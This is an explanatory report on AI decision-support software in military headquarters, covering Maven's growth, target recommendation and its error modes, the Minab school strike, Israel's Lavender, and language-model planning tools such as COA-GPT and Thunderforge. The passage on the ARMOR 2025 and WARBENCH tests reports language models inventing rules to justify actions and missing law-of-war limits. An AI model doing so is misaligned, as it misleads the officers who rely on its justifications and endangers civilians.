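# AI in Military Command and Control, Logistics, and Stockpile and Force Management

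## How a headquarters decides, and what the software does

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in their headquarters to sort incoming reports, track friendly and enemy units, compare plans, schedule aircraft and convoys, and estimate what supplies and spare parts units will need. Most of this software presents information or a recommendation, and an officer decides what to do with it. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, or Maven, which the US company Palantir built and every US combatant command now uses. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from all the services in one region, such as the Middle East, or for one function, such as transport.

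### Commanders, staffs and levels of decision

Command and control (C2) is a commander's authority over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and systems used to exercise it. One officer holds this authority and answers for its use, even when subordinates do nearly all of the work.

A commander of thousands of people cannot read every report or write every order, so a staff does both. US and NATO staffs have numbered sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics, planning and communications. Before an operation, these sections draft several candidate plans, called courses of action, compare them and present them to the commander, who chooses one. The staff then writes the orders, issues them in the commander's name, monitors the operation and repeats the process as new reports arrive.

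Military writers sort decisions into three levels. Tactical decisions concern a single fight, such as which target an artillery battery should fire at in the next ten minutes. Operational decisions join many fights into a campaign across a region, such as where tomorrow's aircraft will go and which units get fuel first. Strategic decisions, made by governments and their most senior officers, set the aims of a war and the resources for it, including how many missiles to buy. The boundaries between levels are loose. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classes NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 as a tactical error, though it set off a diplomatic crisis. The levels matter for software because they provide different amounts of data. A headquarters may make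 hundreds of tactical decisions in a day and see many of the results within hours, but strategic decisions are rare and no two are much alike, which leaves little data for building or testing a system.

### From report to order

Resupplying artillery with ammunition is a good example of how a decision moves through a headquarters, because it involves a lot of information and no dispute about what the commander wants. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe four steps in the US Army's process. Staff officers first forecast how many rounds the guns will need, based on the planned targets, the pace of operations and what the enemy is doing. Each firing unit then reports its stock, rate of use and expected needs over the next 24 to 72 hours. The staff checks these figures, finds out what the supply points hold and writes the ammunition order. The last step is the distribution plan, which requires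 finding trucks, crews and passable roads, and talking to the commanders whose areas the convoy will cross. Officers do most of this by voice, email and chat, and keep the results in spreadsheets and slides.

Software could help at every step, but its use so far is uneven. Maven already holds the planned targets from which the forecast starts. An Army software team is working on a digital status report because the current report has a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Software for the later steps is still a proposal. With data on stocks and transport, Maven could continuously update a draft order for the commander to review and send. A live map of routes would also let it suggest deliveries, much as parcel companies do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that the complete system does not exist. They think writing the software will be easier than getting the data, much of which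 individual units keep in files that no other system can read.

The Marine Corps has gone furthest with the first report. It has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). This saves retyping, but it also sends a wrong entry to everyone at once. If a battery overstates its stock, the forecast, the draft order and the convoy plan will all use the wrong figure, and each will look as neat as if it were right.

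### What a decision-support system is

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and offers information or recommendations which a person may accept or reject. The research literature has no single agreed definition, and the CSET paper proposes a stricter one for systems that use AI. They must perform six functions:

- *Ingest*: the system takes in data of many kinds and connects them in one store that it keeps up to date. Unit positions, weather reports, satellite images and fuel stocks might all go in.
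- *Generate*: it draws from that store what a particular user needs. A logistics planner might get a list of the units most likely to run short of ammunition, with options for resupplying them.
- *Enable*: users can build their own displays, reports and sequences of work. An officer on watch can set up a screen that shows only what that watch has to follow.
- *Automate*: it carries out routine steps that follow a decision. Once a person approves a target, Maven sends the target data and the order to fire to the artillery unit.
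- *Share*: other authorised users see the same information, less whatever they have no right to see. The software can strip secret details from a report before an ally receives it.
- *Interface*: it exchanges data directly with older military systems. The Army's Maven reads the state of artillery units from the existing fire-control network, so nobody has to copy it across by hand.

The definition fits Maven closely because Maven was the case its writers had studied most directly. It excludes much useful military software. For example, a program that only predicts which helicopter gearbox will break next supports a decision without automating or sharing anything. The wider definition includes such programs.

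Inside these systems several quite different techniques do the work. Data fusion combines reports from different sources and works out which of them concern the same object, so that a radar contact and a drone image of one truck become one truck on the map. Image classification assigns a label such as "vehicle" or "radar" to a picture or a part of it, after training on many pictures that people have labelled. Maven puts a yellow box around what such a model finds in drone or satellite footage, and analysts are supposed to check the label, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.)

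Forecasting estimates a future quantity, such as next week's demand for shells, from past records and present conditions. It is least accurate when conditions stop resembling those records, as they do when a war breaks out. Mathematical optimisation takes a goal, such as the shortest total delivery time, and a set of limits, such as the number of trucks, and searches for the plan that best meets the goal within those limits. The plan will be poor if the goal or limits are badly specified.

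Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including summaries, plans and advice. What they write can be fluent but false. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, used them for work that suits them during the 2026 war with Iran. One tool in Maven summarised diplomatic cables about bases and overflight rights. Another gave the commander an account of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five people hours. Both descriptions come from the command's own data chief, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* notes that nobody has independently verified the time savings.

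A single recommendation may depend on several of these techniques. For example, an image classifier finds a launcher, data fusion places it on the map, and another algorithm ranks the aircraft that could strike it by distance, fuel and time. An officer who doubts the recommendation needs to know which of these stages might be wrong.

### Recommending and acting

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. When a system only recommends, nothing happens until somebody acts on its output, and that person can refuse, ask for more evidence or choose something else. Palantir relies on this difference when it says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried in Newsmax.

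The border between advising and acting is less firm in practice. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if their operators chose that setting, so the same equipment could either advise or act. Maven's *automate* function also brings the two close together, because approving a target triggers the message to the guns. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the sequence in public in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how a few mouse clicks turn an object on the screen into a detection, the system proposes ways to attack it, and the user picks one and sends it off for action. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that viewers had wrongly concluded from video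 of the demonstration that AI was running the war.

That official was worried about where the platform goes next. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the official distinguishes a platform that shows a shared picture and suggests targets for people to review from one through which a force conducts its targeting, calling them "two fundamentally different things". A program can move from the first use to the second without changing the rule that a human approves, but what that approval involves changes. An officer with ten minutes and the original images can check a recommendation, but given five seconds and a ranked list, the same officer can do little more than agree with it.

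### Maven from 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find and track objects in drone video, because it had far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor soon afterwards. "Project Maven" is still the name of the wider programme, which includes the image-recognition models. Users see the models' output alongside other data on a platform called the Maven Smart System.

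The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the platform in August 2020. The test went rather badly, but by 2022 the corps had made the platform central to its targeting, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report. That year the Pentagon put the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, in charge of the image models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office, since renamed, paid for the platform's licences and ran its text functions. Those functions have used Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from its contract. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. When CSIS wrote its account, it was unclear which model would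 replace Claude in Maven.

A five-year contract from May 2024 covered five combatant commands and had a ceiling of $480 million, which the Pentagon raised to nearly $1.3 billion in May 2025. Accounts differ on what the larger sum pays for. DefenseScoop treats the contract as being for the platform from the start, whereas CSIS describes it as a contract for Maven generally, to which the Pentagon added work on the platform only in the autumn of 2025.

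In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. This is the closest a US military programme gets to permanent funding, though Congress still votes on the money each year. The memo also moved oversight from NGA to the AI office and future contracting to the Army. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion in the 2027 fiscal year for Maven and a second battle-management platform, the Joint Fires Network.

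Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the CSET paper, told DefenseScoop that the new status was mainly useful as a signal to the services to organise training and maintenance. She also feared a drawback, since she thought Maven had grown so fast because it had so little formal structure. It is not publicly clear whether the change took effect on time. In late November 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still referred to a directive to make Maven a program of record and did not report that the step was complete.

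Officials and the company have given these figures for the number of users. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported the May 2024 plan, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported the two most recent counts.

| Date | Users | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "thousands" (planned) | The new contract, in Albon |
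| 2024 | "tens of thousands" | Palantir's technology chief to Congress, in Newsmax |
| May 2025 | more than 20,000 | CSIS; NGA's director also gave 20,000 |
| January 2026 | about 50,000 | A Pentagon official, in Harper |
| 22 September 2026 | over 100,000 | The same official, in Harper |

The second figure is hard to reconcile with the third, and it came from an executive who was asking Congress for more funding. From May 2025, the numbers are consistent with a doubling every six to eight months. It is unclear from these figures how often a person must log in to count as a user. The Marine Corps has been more specific, reporting that about 5,500 Marines used the system in one month of summer 2026. It then opened accounts to all its units on 1 October.

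Maven's uses have grown along with its number of accounts. Stanley said in September 2026 that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and that the Pentagon was adding supply, readiness and budget data (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). One reason he gave for adding the data was that the war with Iran had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock.

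### Other countries, and what outsiders can check

Several NATO members use Maven, and in 2025 the alliance bought a version of it for its own operational headquarters. Ukraine built Delta, which gathers reports from drones, satellites and observers on a shared digital map. Israel has Gospel and Lavender, which recommend targets. China is experimenting with decision support at both the tactical and the strategic level. The British government promised in its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 to connect sensors and weapons through a "digital targeting web" by 2027. The Pentagon says it is sharing its experience of such systems with close allies, including Britain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find that the Ukrainian, Israeli and Chinese efforts differ substantially, but that all of them pull intelligence together from many sources, usually to support decisions about targets.

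Outsiders can verify little of this, even in the United States, which publishes more than most countries. When DefenseScoop asked the 11 combatant commands in spring 2026 whether the new funding status would disrupt their use of Maven, only Northern Command and Transportation Command answered directly, and both expected no disruption. Most of the others declined to comment or referred the questions to the Pentagon, which cited operational security. Palantir also referred questions to the Pentagon. By November the Pentagon would not confirm who directed the Maven programme, and the AI office's website named only two of its officials.

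The fuller accounts also have limits. CSIS drew partly on unpublished Palantir documents and on the company's demonstrations, which show the software working as its maker intends. The CSET researchers had direct access to Maven but say that secrecy and the rapid spread of new systems restricted their analysis. Readers can learn from these sources what Maven costs, who has accounts and what its screens look like, but not what share of its recommendations officers reject or what share turn out to be wrong.

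## Building the picture and recommending targets

Maven was first used to find targets. More is publicly known about this use than any other, including an error that killed more than a hundred children. Errors can enter at every stage between the first report and the list an officer sees.

### From reports to a ranked list

US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since, according to CSIS. Such sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Staff used to gather this material by hand from systems that could not exchange data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has estimated that gathering took 97% of their time and left 3% for analysis.

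Old reports come in along with new ones. A record may include when an image was taken, when an analyst judged what it showed, and when someone last edited the entry. If the screen shows only the last date, a reviewer can mistake a ten-year-old judgement for a recent one.

The software then has to match reports to objects. CSIS says that Maven displays the result on a single map, but does not describe the matching rules. Most software of this kind compares position, time, speed and type. Suppose a drone films a truck at 10:00 and a radar detects a vehicle six kilometres along the same road at 10:06. The truck could have covered that distance, so the reports may describe one vehicle or two. A loose matching rule will sometimes merge two trucks into one, while a strict rule will sometimes show a reviewer one truck as two symbols moving together. Records of the same building can also go unmatched.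 If one database lists a site by its coordinates and another by a facility number, and nothing links the entries, a correction to one will not reach the other.

Next, an image classifier gives each object a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 for "launcher" means that, by the model's measure, the object resembles the launchers in its training pictures much more than anything else in them. The score can be read as a 95% chance of a launcher only if someone has checked the scores against known answers in similar conditions. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that soldiers at XVIII Airborne Corps noticed one algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and its developers had to improve it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute,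 who expects this problem to be permanent because a battlefield always varies more than the data used to build and test a system.

A wrong label with a high confidence score is hard to spot because it looks the same as a correct one. In unfamiliar terrain, for example, the system may mislabel a water tanker and still show the reviewer a high score. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes Maven as also distinguishing friends, enemies and civilians. This is much harder than telling a truck from a car because the difference often isn't visible in an image, and the article gives no error rate for it.

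Analysts then check the labels. They can reject a box around a farm truck, but they can find a launcher that the model missed only if they also search the unmarked parts of the image.

The decision-maker receives a ranked list. Headquarters rank targets by how much hitting them would serve the commander's aims, and Maven ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit them. Neither ranking measures how certain a target's label is. An apartment block mislabeled "headquarters" will therefore rank above a correctly labeled truck, and the decision-maker will see nothing odd unless the list also shows where each label came from and how old it is.

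### Why most flags can be false

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the objects it looks for are rare. Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of the military objects and 95% of the civilian ones.

| | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as military | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
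| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier labels 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But an officer who works from the flags sees 590 objects, and only 95 of them, about 16%, are military. That percentage is low because the base rate, the share of all objects that are military, is low. If half of the objects were military, as they might be inside a naval base, 95% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. A test on pictures in which half the objects are military is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the flags will be over a city.

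In practice, the proportion can be far lower than 1 in 100. According to Brookings, US Patriot air-defence batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties during the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, and shot down a British and an American jet by mistake. A classifier with the accuracy in the example would have raised about 2,050 false alarms over the same period.

More evidence can fix this. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a given object is military are 1 to 99. The classifier flags 95% of military objects and 5% of civilian ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 19, giving 19 to 99, which is the same 16%. If a second source, such as intercepted radio traffic, is equally accurate, makes its mistakes for unrelated reasons, and also points to a military object, the odds rise by another factor of 19, to 361 to 99, or about 78%. The second check keeps about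 90 of the 95 real targets and only 25 of the 495 false ones. A third such source would raise the probability to nearly 99%. Each check also discards a few real targets, and three checks together lose about 14 of the original 100.

All of this depends on the sources being independent. If the second source is a database that copied its entry from the first, the two will match every time, whether the first was right or wrong. All 590 flags then pass the check and 16% of them are still correct, although each now appears to have two sources.

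An analyst who sees the picture already labeled falls between these cases. If the analyst judges independently half the time, with 95% accuracy, and otherwise accepts the label, about 26% of the targets that pass this check will be military, compared with 78% for a fully independent check. A reviewer therefore has to trace each source back to the sensor or person that produced it before counting sources.

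### What "20 people for 2,000" measured

The best-known figure for Maven's benefits comes from XVIII Airborne Corps. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the corps, with about 20 people in its cell, could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

Her team based its study on interviews with current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, held between June 2023 and February 2024. Many of them had therefore built or used the system. The team also watched one development exercise in June 2023. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked with CSET on the analysis.

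The two sides of the comparison differ in more than their software. The corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The headcounts may not be comparable either, because the 20 are the people in the corps's cell, while the 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported the earlier one. At least 21 companies supplied software for the exercises, and their engineers are not among the 20.

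"Performance" here means efficiency. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by how efficient targeting had become, and Probasco doesn't give a rate of wrong identifications alongside the headcounts. An exercise would be a good place to measure this rate, because the organisers know what every practice target is. The comparison is decent evidence of a large saving in labour, but it doesn't show whether the 20 made more or fewer mistakes than the 2,000.

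The claim has become less precise with repetition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco now date the achievement to 2022, while CSIS ties it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Chad Wahlquist of Palantir, whom Sandboxx calls Maven's chief architect, has said he saw statistics in which 20 people replace the 2,000 intelligence officers that targeting would "normally" need, although the original comparison was with one cell in one war.

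Probasco reported that army leaders hoped firing units would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target. Sandboxx presents 1,000 nominations an hour as something Maven can already do. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision and no time for anything else.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS credits Maven with helping to make this possible and says the number of strikes was ten times what US forces could manage before, but does not name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. It also cites an anonymous official's estimate, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and language models make it another five times faster.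 CSIS gives no measurements to support either figure.

Officials have described the software's role only in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said on 11 March that his forces used a variety of AI tools to sift data and that humans always made the final decision to strike. He did not name Maven, but according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), other senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons.

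The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. In past wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check it against the aims of the operation. People involved in an internal Pentagon review told the reporters that, before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Lawyers, analysts and commanders still reviewed the targets afterwards, but they had less time to do so because of an order for an overwhelming first strike.

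The figure of 1,000 is the number of targets struck. The Pentagon has not published how many targets Maven recommended, how many of them were removed by officers, or how many turned out to be wrong, though at least one did.

### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The Los Angeles Times reported that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible.

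The mistake had been in US records for years. In 2013 the school and a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps formed one compound. Satellite images described in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* show that by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. A US analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

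Two people briefed on the early findings told CNN that CENTCOM built the target coordinates from outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (carried by KSL as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, in which the school did not appear. This seems inconsistent with the commercial images, which show the separate school well before 2019.

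In July CNN reported that the targeting databases had carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. Three people told the network that senior commanders approved strikes despite the warnings, and two of them said the commanders did so to save time. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites such as this one until later. That order makes sense if the worry is that a target may move, but it doesn't account for changes in how a building is used.

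The site then went into Maven under its old label. CENTCOM gave the Guard's navy high priority, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the internal investigation told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people working from outdated information.

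If these officials are right, the wrong label came from a record that people had failed to correct. None of the accounts describes an image classifier labeling the school a military building. The software carried the label forward and helped move the site up a list quickly, when people were doing little checking. The finding about over-reliance concerns the staff, but it also counts against whoever trained them and told them what Maven could do. The coordinates and the recommendation both relied on old information about the site, so their agreement was not independent confirmation, as with the copied database in the example above.

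It is still unclear whether Maven showed the databases' warnings to the people approving the strike. CNN reported that commanders saw warnings and overrode them, while Bloomberg reported that some staff waited for warnings that never came. Both accounts may be true of different people. A clearer display would have helped the staff who were waiting, but it would have done little about commanders who had already decided to go ahead.

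Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced CENTCOM's team from ten people to one, and commanders had also chosen to keep the team out of planning. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike and another that day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes. They also found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the Minab target, which the law of war requires.

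Almost everything known about the internal inquiry comes from people who spoke anonymously. The Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) published a letter in July asking Hegseth what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and why the school stayed on the list for years. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

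### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raised the question of how thoroughly people check its recommendations. The Israeli military's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while its Lavender system identifies people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources said that early in the war the army checked a sample of several hundred of these names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. They said it then let officers adopt the lists with little further checking. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man.

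Unlike the 95% in the worked example, that 90% comes from people the system had already flagged, so it takes the base rate into account. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked by mistake. That number doesn't include any family members or neighbours whom a strike on a correctly marked person might kill.

The Israeli army rejected the account in a statement the Guardian published at the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

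The army's description of the software and the officers' description of their work are partly compatible, since officers under pressure can use a database that cross-references intelligence as a target list. The main disagreement is over what people did after a name came up, and the army has not published the records of checks and rejections that could settle it.

### Whether the software can spare civilians

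People also make these mistakes without AI. US forces bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021 after US forces misidentified the target. Probasco describes the manual process of finding and approving targets as having many opportunities for error. Supporters of decision-support software can fairly argue that it should be compared with tired staff copying coordinates between eight or nine systems, which is how the Pentagon's AI chief has described the work before Maven.

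At Minab, a program that compared each target record with newer images, and with notes about the same place in other databases, could have shown the analyst's 2019 remarks to the people approving the strike. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg anonymously that it has already caught some anomalies. Maven can also show civilian populations on the same map as friendly forces, according to CSIS. This could help a planner choose a safer weapon or a different hour for a strike.

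Brookings summarises a different argument for the technology from Larry Lewis, who studied the Patriot incidents for the Center for Naval Analyses. He argues that crews who fear for their lives fire early, whereas an uncrewed aircraft can wait, or fly closer for a better look, because losing it costs only money. Lewis calls this "tactical patience", and it means giving up some speed.

Speed complicates the case for the software, because a headquarters that saves several hours on a target list can spend them on checking or on more targets. Before the attack on Iran, the administration wanted more targets, and most of the people whose job was to look for schools were gone. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it cites no error rates. Testing the claim would require comparing wrong strikes with and without the software,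 on similar targets and with similar time to check them, and the Pentagon has not published such a comparison.

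## Generating and checking courses of action

Once a headquarters knows where its forces are and what it wants to attack or defend, its staff must plan which units go where, when, and with what support. Software can now draft such a plan in seconds, but people still need minutes to check it. The best-known tests of this software do not report how well people checked the plans.

### How a staff compares plans

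*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into four steps: mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis and decision. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires, what forces and time it has, and what it may not do. During the analysis step, it tests each course of action, often in a wargame in which one officer plays the enemy and responds to every move.

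Intelligence officers predict what the enemy is likely to do. Park and colleagues warn that a plan built on a wrong prediction may fail and put troops at greater risk.

A staff holds each plan to four tests. Two US Army researchers, Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, define them briefly:

- *Suitable*: the plan can accomplish the mission's objective.
- *Feasible*: it can do so within the limits of time, space and resources.
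- *Acceptable*: the advantage it gains justifies the cost and risk.
- *Distinguishable*: it differs significantly from the other plans.

Suppose a brigade must take a town across a river by dawn. A plan to cross at the north bridge is suitable if it ends with the brigade holding the town. It isn't feasible if the march takes seven hours and dawn is five hours away. Even a feasible plan may be unacceptable if the commander expects to lose half the tanks for a town of little value. Three plans that all use the north bridge are hardly distinct, because all three fail if the enemy destroys it.

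A program can test feasibility with arithmetic, provided its data are right. Acceptability is harder to test, because someone has to decide how many losses the objective is worth. Staffs often handle this by scoring plans on several criteria. Suppose a fast plan gets 5 points for speed and 2 for avoiding losses, while a slow plan gets 2 and 4. The fast plan wins 7 to 6 if both criteria count equally, but the slow plan wins 10 to 9 if losses count double. Software that ranks plans also needs weights for its criteria, and whoever sets them makes part of the commander's decision.

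### Search programs and language models

One way to automate planning is to have a program search for plans within explicit limits, as in mathematical optimisation. Suppose a planner must pick one of 12 aircraft, one of four weapons, one of three tankers and one of six take-off times, which gives 864 combinations. A program can discard every combination in which the aircraft would run out of fuel or the tanker is busy, and rank the rest by arrival time. Real problems have far too many combinations to try one by one, so programs use mathematical shortcuts.

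An officer can find out exactly why a rule-based program rejected a plan, for example because the plan was 900 kg short of fuel. Park and colleagues consider this transparency the main strength of rule-based systems. The weakness is that these systems apply only the rules someone wrote.

A language model can write a plan without a complete list of rules. An officer gives it a description of the mission, forces and terrain, often with extracts from doctrine. The model can use guidance that nobody has turned into numbers, such as a commander's wish to keep one road open for refugees. But the way it produces text doesn't guarantee that its fuel calculations are correct or that every unit in the plan exists.

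Language models overlook legal limits that military planners are expected to notice. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of test scenarios for military decisions, measured how often models' answers complied with the law of war. The best model scored 92%, and a small model designed to run on portable devices scored 31%. Models that identified more of the legal constraints in a scenario also broke fewer of them, so the researchers attribute most violations to missed constraints. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up another 27%.

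A model's own justification is a poor safeguard against this. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another test based on military doctrine, models did better at picking out facts than at weighing competing values, and some invented rules when asked to justify an action. An officer therefore has to check that the rules a model cites in support of a plan are real.

A language model could turn the commander's guidance into goals and limits, and a search program could then build plans that meet them. An officer would still need to check the limits, since a mistake in them would affect every plan.

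### From COA-GPT to Thunderforge

COA-GPT was an early attempt to have a language model draft courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich built it on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. They gave the model the position of every unit, a few sentences of doctrine on the standard forms of attack and defence, and two possible commands: move to a point while fighting anything on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. The model had to give every friendly unit one command and explain why the plan passed the four tests. A person could then ask for changes in plain English.

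The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The 16 friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed and each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge.

The researchers had each version of COA-GPT generate five plans, and ran each plan ten times. The best version's average score was 3.4% below that of a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times. Even without human corrections, the text-only version beat earlier programs that had learned by trial and error, one of which needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. COA-GPT needed no training for the scenario and wrote a plan in seconds.

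Several features of the test make the result less impressive. COA-GPT did better after a person had corrected its plans, and the corrections, which were the same in every run, contained tactical advice, such as sending both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The enemy also followed a fixed script, holding its positions at the crossings while one aircraft unit flew a set patrol. The 50 runs tested five plans ten times each, which adds little information over running each plan once because the game is mostly deterministic.

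COA-GPT's plans also led to the loss of more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because each unit kept its opening order for the whole battle, while the human expert and the other programs could adjust as they went. The scoring treats one friendly loss and one enemy loss as an even trade, so a plan could earn a high score with casualties that many commanders would find unacceptable.

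Current systems use stronger models and divide the work among several of them. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, chose Scale AI to lead a prototype called Thunderforge. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Thunderforge combines Scale AI's software with a data platform from Anduril and language models from Microsoft, and its first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command.

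Thunderforge mainly critiques war plans. It uses several AI agents, programs that pursue a task through a series of steps, to examine a plan from the viewpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners missed. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. The developers also intend to connect the agents to internal databases and military simulations, which would let the agents test claims about fuel or range instead of only discussing them.

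The public accounts don't report how many weaknesses the agents flagged in the exercise, or how many were real. Agents running on the same language model are also likely to miss the same things, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Scale AI promises that the agents will work "always under human oversight", but doesn't say how much time the overseer will have to review their work.

Chinese engineers have automated part of the analysis step. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025) used language models to write reports on simulated battles and separate tools to do the calculations. Each report took one to five minutes. Three people and three other language models marked the reports out of 10, and the best ones scored between about 7.7 and 9. Accuracy made up only 30% of the mark and layout made up 20%, so a report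 with the lowest possible mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 7.3, slightly more than some of the real reports received. A commander using such a report to choose between two plans would want to see the accuracy mark separately.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has directly compared people and planning software in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each round, companies and a team of Air Force programmers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then use the tools in a simulated war. The Air Force divides command and control into roughly 50 decisions, and most rounds test one of them.

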